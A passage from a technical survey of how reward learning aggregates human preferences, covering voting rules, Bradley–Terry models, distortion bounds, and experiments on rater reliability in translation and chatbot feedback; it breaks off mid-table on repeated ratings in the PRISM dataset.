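*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single rater labels each comparison. One label is automatically the majority among the people asked, so the reward model agrees with the recorded majorities. This is only partly reassuring, because the rater may belong to the 40%. If different people label many similar pairs, the average of their labels again reflects the 60/40 split, and the reward model again learns the Borda ranking.

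### Rankings don't show how much people care

Should the developer prefer A or B? One common standard is average utility, where a utility is a number for how much a reply is worth to a user. Here are two sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, that fit exactly the same rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40%, in both cases | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The 60%, if the warning annoys them | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
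| The 60%, if the warning hardly matters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average if the warning annoys them | **0.60** | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Average if the warning hardly matters | 0.60 | **0.94** | 0.20 |

The two cases differ only in how much the majority values B. A is better on average if the majority values B at less than one third, and B is better if they value it at more. No voting rule that uses only the rankings can choose correctly in both cases. If the warning annoys the majority, Borda picks the worse reply, even though most people in every pairwise comparison prefer the reply with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

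Real users don't always choose in line with their ranking, and this inconsistency is useful. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A rarely will. Suppose each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_x - u_y)\big)$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are that user's utilities. Here $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. At $\beta = 0$ users choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the reply they value more. (The previous section used $\beta$ for how hard training pushes the AI model, which is a different quantity.) At $\beta = 4.6$, a user picks a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time.

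At that value, both rules give the correct result in both cases. If the warning hardly matters to the majority, they choose A over B only 61% of the time, and A's share among all users falls to 37%, so B wins under either rule. If the warning annoys the majority, they choose A 98% of the time. A then beats B with 59% of the votes and also wins the Borda count, by 0.61 to 0.60.

The votes still understate strong preferences, because the logistic curve flattens. At $\beta = 4.6$, a utility gap of 0.1 raises a user's chance of choosing the better reply to 11 percentage points above 50%. A gap ten times as large raises it to only 49 points above. Widening the gap further barely changes the votes. If one user prefers A by 100 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and another prefers B by 5, both nearly always choose their favourite, so their pooled votes are almost evenly split. Procaccia, Schiffer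 and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with two users, two replies and unlimited comparisons, an estimate of average utility can be wrong by any amount.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was using, and facts that only the rater could see.

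Their main illustration is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons if users always choose the option that gives them more utility.

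If the reward model knew the user's income, it could avoid this by scoring the same reply differently for different users. Hidden context isn't always so harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden factors add the same kind of independent random variation to every reply, under mild conditions on that variation. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because income strongly affects the value of one reply but has little effect on the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each reply, which can at least reveal that a reply is contested.

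They also measured the effect of one kind of hidden context on real labels. Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons combines two jobs. In one part raters chose the more helpful reply, and in the other the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts doesn't know which criterion produced a label. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

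| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the labels produced a compromise between the two criteria that no rater had been asked to make. The experiment didn't compare voting rules, so it doesn't show that Borda counting in particular caused the failures. This case is also easy to remedy because the developer knows which criterion each rater used, but differences in raters' values are harder to record.

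### A reason to misreport

Under the Borda count, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the example, the 60% want A but get B. If some of them claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls and A's stays the same. Once just over a third of them do this (a little more than 20% of all users), B's score drops below A's 0.6 and A wins. They need to lie only when comparing B with C, and C still comes last.

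With majority labels, A wins anyway, so these users have no reason to lie. In some other situations, though, voters can gain by lying under Copeland. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this is true of every deterministic voting rule in which any of three or more options can win, unless one voter decides everything.

Most paid raters probably don't care enough about the final model to try to steer it by lying, and a rater who sees a few random pairs would struggle to know which lie would help. Strategic lying is a more realistic worry when users with a cause can submit feedback in large numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to lie, but they don't report finding any who did.

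### Near-duplicate replies

Borda scores also depend on which other replies happen to be in the dataset. AI models often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Suppose the dataset contains four versions of B, and users are indifferent between them. Each version wins 40% of its comparisons with A, half of those with each of the other three versions, and all of those with C. Its Borda score is

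$$\frac{0.4 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1}{5} = 0.58$$

A still scores 0.6, so it now wins even though no user has changed their mind. Extra copies of C would have the opposite effect, since each gives B another unanimous win.

Procaccia and colleagues call such replies approximate clones. They require that adding a clone hardly change any existing score, and that the clone's own score be close to the original's. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't meet these requirements. Their alternative weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset. Four versions of B then share roughly the weight that one would have had. If A, B and C each represent an equally large region, B regains its lead.

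The correction requires a measure of how similar two texts are. Software may rate an email with the deposit warning and one without it as near-duplicates, even though users disagree about exactly that difference. Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method is robust for a given distance measure, assuming people place similar value on replies that are close by that measure. They also tested it on AI-written answers to a single prompt, where adding clones changed the standard scores much more than the weighted scores. AI models served as the raters, so the test shows that the calculation works as intended but not how much clones distort real human data.

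### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how bad these problems can get. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users choose according to the formula above, with the same $\beta$. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 could deliver as little as half the best achievable average utility for some populations.

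Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 5% of users value one special reply at 1 and all other replies at 0. The other 95% value the special reply at 0 and the rest at about 0.022. At $\beta = 4.6$, every comparison then comes out at 50%, because the mild preferences of the many balance the strong preferences of the few. The special reply gives 2.3 times as much utility on average, but nothing in the pooled votes identifies it. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

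$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. The formula gives 2.34 at $\beta = 4.6$ and is close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. More consistent users make the guarantee worse, because their choices show which reply they prefer but little about how strongly.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, reaches this limit. It uses a model that predicts what share of people prefer one reply to another, rather than giving each reply a score. It then trains the AI model towards a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average. If one reply beats every other by majority, the mix contains only that reply. In the running example, that reply is A when users choose strictly by their rankings.

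Nash learning differs most from the other methods when majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. If a third of users rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Nash learning would produce each reply a third of the time, a mix that voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a reply don't affect the method but near-copies still can.

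Nash learning's guarantee follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Nash learning chooses a mix of replies that at least ties in votes with every alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. At $\beta = 4.6$, a mild preference can count for up to 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest one, so the mix's average utility can fall short of the highest by at most that factor. The upper bound for RLHF contains the factor twice, because RLHF compares two replies by how often each wins against other replies.

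| | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the original model | about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ |
| Limited drift | about $\beta/2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Limited drift, and some pairs of replies appear together more often than chance | about $\beta/2$ | no limit |

These are approximations for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 4.6$ and with no limit on drift, the upper bound for RLHF is about 5.5.

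Gölz and colleagues obtain the exponential result from a case with three replies. Most users love reply Z, but the original model almost never writes it and limited training can't make it common, so the choice that matters is between X and Y. For illustration, suppose 95% of users value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while 5% value Y at 1 and the other two at 0. At $\beta = 4.6$, X beats Z in 4.8% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 5.9%. If Z appears in the data a hundred times as often as X or Y, the fit depends mostly on these comparisons, and Y gets a higher score than X. Yet X would beat Y in 68% of direct comparisons, and its average utility is almost four times as high.

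### The 2026 reply

This case depends on the data being full of a reply that the original model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without that mismatch. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues gave an answer in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the second refines the first rather than contradicting it.

Oko and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps extreme scores. They show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and isn't inherent in RLHF. For what they call a representative range of penalties for drift, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a reply appears in the comparison data and how often the original model writes it. Because $B$ is logarithmic, it is 4.6 for a hundredfold mismatch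 and only 13.8 for a millionfold one. If the two frequencies match, distortion is at most of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor, though that constant could matter in practice. The conference summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

A developer can come close to meeting this condition by having raters compare replies from the model about to be trained. Reusing a public dataset of other models' replies may violate it badly. The result therefore weakens the case for replacing RLHF with Nash learning, at least for developers who collect their own comparisons and clip the scores.

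### Worst cases and real data

These bounds all describe the worst-case population that the assumptions allow, so they don't estimate how much utility users of an actual chatbot lose. Estimating that would require knowing users' utilities, which comparisons don't reveal.

The Borda and Copeland rules also can't disagree about a prompt that has only two replies, and Anthropic's dataset has just two for each conversation. With that dataset, the rules can conflict only across prompts, when the reward model learns a general pattern, such as that raters usually prefer emails with warnings. How the model generalises may matter as much as the voting rule. InstructGPT's raters ranked more than two replies per prompt, which is closer to the setting of the theorem.

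Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models, ranked the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, and that showing new and highly ranked models more often could make this worse. They don't estimate how large the error is in the actual rankings.

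More information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to tell an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Raters could also report their utilities directly as numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to those numbers by least squares recovers the average utility of each reply. This works only if raters use the scale in the same way and can report their utilities reliably.

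## Controlled rating experiments: how reliable bandit feedback is and whether a model can learn from it

The fullest experimental tests of whether people can give reliable scores come from machine translation. Researchers can compute a clean score by comparing an output with a human reference translation, then measure how much worse a system learns from people's scores than from the computed one. This check is rarely possible with chatbots. The usual computed score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

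### A simulation with imperfect raters

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used computed scores in place of human ratings. They started with systems that could already translate German or Chinese into English. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once and received a score for each translation. A second model, the critic, predicted what each score would be. Training made a translation more likely if its score was above the prediction and less likely if its score was below. With exact scores, this raised BLEU on new texts by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese.

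They then distorted the scores to imitate people. If $s$ is the true score, between 0 and 1, the system received one of these instead:

| Rater | Score received | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | $\text{round}(gs)/g$ | None with six or more levels |
| Noisy | A random draw with mean $s$ and variance $\lambda\,\sigma(s)^2$ | About 30% smaller at human noise levels ($\lambda = 1$) |
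| Harsh or generous | $s^\rho$ | Mostly under 10% smaller, but up to 35% smaller for the harshest |

With $g = 5$ there are six possible scores, so a true score of 0.34 is rounded to 0.4. A very harsh rater ($\rho = 4$) turns 0.3 into 0.008, while a very generous one ($\rho = 0.25$) turns it into 0.74. The noise level $\sigma(s)$ came from real crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations. The crowdworkers disagreed most about middling translations, with a standard deviation of about 32 points where the average rating was 50 out of 100.

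Noise did the most damage, but the systems still improved at five times the human variance. They also improved when scores could only be 0 or 1, like a thumbs up or down. At a fifth of the human variance, the noise caused no loss. Averaging five independent ratings reduces the variance to a fifth, so five raters per translation would have removed the loss, though the same budget could instead buy single ratings of five times as many translations.

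These results are encouraging for bandit feedback, but the simulated noise was easy to overcome. It was centred on the true score and didn't depend on what the translation contained, so it averaged out over 165,000 ratings. Nguyen and colleagues note that real noise probably depends on the input, in which case more ratings may not remove it.

### The 2018 experiment

Star ratings from eBay users had failed to improve a translation system, and Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suspected that the ratings were unreliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they therefore ran an experiment with human raters. They measured how well the raters agreed, trained a reward model on the ratings, and used that model to train a translation system.

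The experiment used German sentences from TED talks, each translated by two systems, one general and one adapted to such talks. It included 400 pairs of translations, chosen to be similar in length but as different as possible in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In another task, 14 students saw the 400 pairs and chose the translation they preferred, with "no preference" as an option. All the students were fluent in both languages, and none saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items came up twice.

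Raters agreed about as much on scores (Krippendorff's alpha 0.23) as on choices (0.24), although many researchers expect choices to be more reliable. The students found choosing only slightly easier than scoring, rating choosing 5.7 and scoring 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

Some items were harder to rate than others. Everyone preferred a translation about "multicellular communities" to one about "multi-tent communities", but raters split over a pair that differed in little more than "something" and "anything". Among the translations rated singly, raters disagreed about one that translated the first of two sentences well but left out the second. The instructions didn't specify how much an omission should lower the rating, so raters had to decide for themselves.

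Raters disagreed about scores partly because they used the scale differently. Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for this by standardising the scores, subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. A 4 from someone who averages 3 then counts the same as a 5 from someone who averages 4, if their scores are equally spread out. This raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28, but there is no comparable correction for choices.

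Raters sometimes answered a repeated item differently the second time, as also happened with the chatbot comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the raters who did this most. Keeping the eight most self-consistent raters raised alpha for standardised scores to 0.51, and keeping the five most consistent raised alpha for choices to 0.39. Keeping all the raters but dropping the items they disagreed on most, while retaining at least 70% of items, gave an alpha of 0.32 for scores and 0.35 for choices.

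### Two reward models

The next step was to train a reward model on each kind of feedback. For scores, the researchers averaged the standardised ratings of each translation, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and fitted the model by regression. It learned to minimise the squared error between the rating $r_i$ and its own prediction $\hat r_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \hat r_i)^2$$

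For choices, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, using the share of raters who preferred each translation as a soft label.

Eight hundred translations are very few for this purpose, so they added 90,000 translations of other texts, scored against reference translations. During training, four out of five sampled examples came from this extra data.

They tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predicted ranking with a ranking by edit rate, the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into the reference. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the rank correlation was 0.22 for the regression model and 0.13 for the Bradley–Terry model. A perfect match would be 1, so both models predicted translation quality only weakly. Replacing the human feedback with clean computed scores raised the regression model's correlation only to 0.26 and left the Bradley–Terry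 model's at 0.13.

### Learning from a log

A developer can also skip the reward model and train directly on the rated translations. This is called off-policy learning, because the ratings belong to outputs of an earlier system rather than the one in training. The developer has a log of $H$ source sentences $x_h$, translations $y_h$ and ratings $r_h$, and adjusts the system's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

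$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\,\bar p_\theta(y_h \mid x_h), \qquad \bar p_\theta(y_h \mid x_h) = \frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x_h)}{\sum_{b \in B} p_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the system gives to a translation, and $B$ is the current small batch of logged examples.

Without the division, the system would also learn to repeat bad translations. Suppose a batch holds two translations, rated 0.9 and 0.3. The system could then increase its total by making either one more likely. With the division, the two shares add up to 1, so any increase in the bad translation's share comes out of the good one's.

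A log is still seriously limited because it contains no ratings for translations that the old system didn't produce. The new system can learn that a logged translation was poor, but not what would have been better. A reward model addresses this by estimating ratings for new translations. In the 2018 experiment, the system sampled five translations of each German sentence, the reward model scored them, and the system learned to favour those that scored well. The researchers kept the samples close to the system's usual output because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data.

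The final BLEU scores on TED talks were as follows:

| Training signal | Human feedback | Clean computed scores |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Log of 800 rated translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on scores | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model trained on scores from the 8 most consistent raters | 28.1 | – |
| Unlimited exact scores, no reward model | – | 32.5 |

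Human feedback produced a gain of at most 1.1 points, a fifth of the 5.5 points gained with unlimited exact scores. But when the amount of feedback was the same, human ratings did almost as well as clean ones.

### Whether reliability made the difference

On their conference poster, Kreutzer and colleagues credited "normalized, filtered 5-point feedback" with the best reliability, learnability and translation gains. In the paper, they also argue that reliable ratings produce better reward models, which produce better translations, but the numbers only weakly support this.

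Filtering the raters is the most direct test. It raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51, yet the reward model barely improved and the BLEU score stayed at 28.1. One likely explanation is that the reward model learned from averages. If raters' errors are independent, a standard formula gives the approximate reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

Filtering made each remaining rater more reliable but left fewer of them to average. The two effects nearly cancel:

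| Feedback | Alpha between raters | Estimated reliability of the average | Reward model's rank correlation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, 16 raters | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Scores, 8 raters | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 28.1 |
| Choices, 14 raters | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Choices, 5 raters | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.13 | not reported |

The averages were thus fairly reliable before any filtering. Because the experiment used averages, it didn't test learning from a single rating per output, which is what most deployed systems collect. A single standardised score had a reliability of only about 0.28.

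Scores may have beaten choices because they contained more information. The students' scores covered 800 translations, while their choices covered 400 pairs and didn't show whether both translations in a pair were good or both bad. The simulated choices were also weak by design, because Kreutzer and colleagues converted computed scores into preference probabilities with a formula that gives a perfect translation only a 73% chance of beating a worthless one. Reliability doesn't explain the advantage of scores, since the two kinds of feedback were equally reliable before standardising, and scores had the same advantage in the simulation, which had no human noise.

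Another problem is that all the human feedback came from 30 sets of answers about a few hundred sentences, and the chosen pairs differed more in quality than typical pairs would. Kreutzer and colleagues also don't report a run with only the 90,000 computed scores, so some of the 1.1-point gain may have come from those scores rather than from the students' feedback. The experiment does show that averaged human ratings, supplemented with computed scores, can improve a translation system about as much as the same number of clean ratings.

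### Agreement in later comparisons of scores and choices

Seven years later, professional translators agreed no better than the students had. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators judge each translation in three ways. When they marked the errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they chose the better of two translations, it was 0.24 for both. Alpha was highest, at 0.25 and 0.36, when they marked errors with two translations side by side.

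The comparisons were hard because the systems in each pair were similar in quality. Seeing both translations helped the translators apply the same standard to each. When the same error occurred in both Chinese–English translations, they marked it in the same place 68% of the time if they saw the translations side by side, compared with 27% if they saw them separately. Simply choosing the better translation was about a third cheaper than marking errors in single translations, but hardly more reliable. The advantage of side-by-side marking therefore seems to come from seeing two outputs while still judging each in detail.

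Choices produced more agreement than ratings in judgements of art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, five experts per category judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be widest for the most subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. The experts made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 ratings, which would favour choices, but choices still had the advantage when the researchers equalised the numbers. A small human study in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons.

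Raters forced to choose the better of two chatbot replies may not find either one better. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another because they felt that a reply either made sense in the conversation or didn't. The researchers replaced the comparison with a yes-or-no question. The more reliable format therefore seems to depend on what raters are judging, and these experiments don't support a general rule.

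### Scores and choices can favour different replies

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores and choices for the same chatbot replies and checked whether people chose the reply with the higher score. The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons, but most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats gave opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, or about a third of those in which both had a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since people also differ when they all use the same format.

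Bansal and colleagues found that inconsistent results were more common when the replies were close in quality. They suggest that raters weigh criteria such as accuracy and coherence differently when they score a reply on its own than when they compare two. In one example, raters who compared the replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, but raters who scored the dense reply on its own gave it a low score because it hadn't followed the instructions.

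The format can also affect which model appears better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. Human judges then evaluated these picks against those of a reference model. When judges chose between replies, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When judges gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The large advantage of training on choices disappeared, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the order reversed. GPT-3.5 provided the training feedback, so this result is more about human evaluation than about learning from human feedback.

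Choosing between two replies may also draw attention to irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI judges by rewriting the reply a judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewrite changed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the replies directly and in 9% when it scored them separately. When two replies followed their instructions equally well, AI judges gave them the same score at least 84% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. Human raters may behave differently, but if they share such a bias, they could agree more often when choosing between replies without being more accurate.

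### Reward models trained on scores and on choices

The closest chatbot counterpart to the 2018 comparison is by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a predecessor of the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset. Raters scored two replies separately and then chose between them, stating whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested how often they ranked a good reply above a worse one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such comparisons:

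| Reward model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the usual loss for each pair by $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how much better the winner was:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

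A strong preference therefore counts up to three times as much as a slight one. With this weighting, choices did about as well as scores, so most of their disadvantage came from ignoring the strength of each preference. Combining the two formats worked best, probably because each captures something the other misses. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one reply.

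The comparison covers only replies on which raters largely agreed, so it can't show which format is better for contested replies. Wang and colleagues discarded comparisons where raters' preferences varied widely, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. This raised a weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) measured the strength of preferences by asking five raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one reply with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. They divided each rater's amounts by that rater's own standard deviation, much as Kreutzer and colleagues had standardised scores. The raters reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing between the replies.

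The case for asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer comes from voting theory, with prompts in place of voters. If one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers, plain choices favour the second model by two to one, because they don't record how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best model from plain choices alone, however many choices it has.

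In one test, raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. The difference comes entirely from the 48 cases in which the two methods disagreed. In full training, the method that used amounts picked the preferred reply about as often as ordinary DPO (51.6% and 51.1%), but it did better on the pairs that raters valued most and worse on matters of style. On Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4, it won 5.9% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 3.8%. These gains are small and the model is weak, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

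### Instructed raters and ordinary users

None of these experiments shows how reliable ordinary users are. The students in 2018 could read both German and English, but many people use a translation system because they can't read the original. They can tell whether a translation is fluent but often not whether it is correct. The students also had to rate everything on a list, while users choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

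The methods that raised agreement also need many ratings from each person. A developer can't standardise the scores of someone who rates one reply, or check whether that person is self-consistent. The developer also won't normally have 16 users rating the same output, and so has to average across similar outputs instead.

Users may also know things that paid raters don't. A tenant who has sent an email the chatbot wrote knows whether the landlord accepted it, while a rater can only guess. Users' ratings could therefore agree with each other less than paid raters' do and still be better evidence of whether the replies were useful.

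The 2018 experiment does not show why the eBay ratings failed. The students differed from eBay's users, but the texts, the number of ratings per translation and the training data differed too. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to collect scores from users and instructed raters for the same outputs, then train the same system on each set.

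## Repeated ratings: whether one person gives the same answer twice

Two raters may disagree because they hold different values, but that can't explain why one rater gives conflicting answers to the same item. The rater may have changed their mind, made a mistake, or had no settled view to report. Repeated items therefore show how much disagreement a dataset would contain even if all raters shared the same values.

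Some conflicting answers are non-attitudes, which people without an opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others come from constructed preferences, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995. People often have no ready-made ranking of their options, so when asked they build one from whatever considerations come to mind. A rater who thinks of the deposit may prefer the reply that warns the tenant about it, and on another day prefer the short email. Ghafouri and colleagues regard answers based on constructed preferences as weak evidence, because the considerations are real even if raters weigh them differently at different times.

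Repeated ratings can't show that raters interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from one another, because raters who each stick to their own interpretation will pass every retest. To find these differences, a developer would have to interview the raters or compare how different groups answer particular items.

### Weak preferences and coin tosses

Suppose a rater picks reply A with probability $p$ each time, regardless of earlier answers. Two answers then match with probability

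$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the chatbot retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same reply in 68% of comparisons after three days. This rate would result if every rater had an 80% chance of picking their favourite each time ($0.64 + 0.04$), or if raters had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64% ($0.36 + 0.32$). Every label carries some information in the first case, but most labels carry none in the second.

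Asking raters about each item twice can't tell us which explanation is right, but asking ten times could. Raters would give the same answer all ten times on 11% of items if they had a weak preference on every item, and on 36% if they had firm preferences on some items and answered the rest at random.

The 68% figure is also rough. It comes from only ten people, and a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so the other 32% were not all reversals. Raters repeated 73.9% of their 46 strong preferences and 58.6% of their 29 slight ones. One would expect strong preferences to be repeated more often, but with so few ratings the difference could be chance.

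### Ten sessions of the same moral choices

The best retest data come from outside chatbot research. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, sometimes with the patients' positions on the screen swapped. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a given pair that matched their more frequent choice, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

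Among the 52 people analyzed, stability averaged at least 99% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed and 86–88% on three pairs that divided them. On the divisive pairs, two answers from the same person would match roughly 80% of the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. Boerstler and colleagues had already excluded every session with a failed attention check, and people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one pair). The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to features such as years of life gained. People wavered more when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores, as they would if their preferences were weak. The correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43, though this is slightly circular because the repeated answers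 also helped to determine the weights.

People were inconsistent in their apparent rules as well as in single answers. Models fitted separately to two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Fitting a model to one session's answers explains only some of the disagreement, because models fitted to a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

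### Judging similarity, and swapped choices

People can be more consistent than this about chatbot text when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again, in reverse order, after a long delay, and every second rating was within one point of the first. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since a one-point shift on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

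In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a trick from psychology to test whether raters know what they have just chosen. Fifty raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After each of four comparisons, Wu immediately showed the rater the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Raters did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the reply they had rejected.

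Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct their preferences. However, no rater chose a second time, so the experiment doesn't show that their labels would have changed. The raters could no longer see both replies. Some may also have noticed the swaps but said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of them. The result is better evidence against relying on raters' written reasons than against relying on their choices.

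### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental ones. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots about subjects they chose and rated the replies with a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the raters didn't see.

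Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and giving different scores to different replies isn't inconsistent. In an appendix, they report a much higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, but don't explain the difference. That larger pool probably includes many different replies to a single prompt.

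The strictest test uses the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. One person had typed "Hello", received the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers sorted the 44 pairs by likely cause:

| Type of content | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
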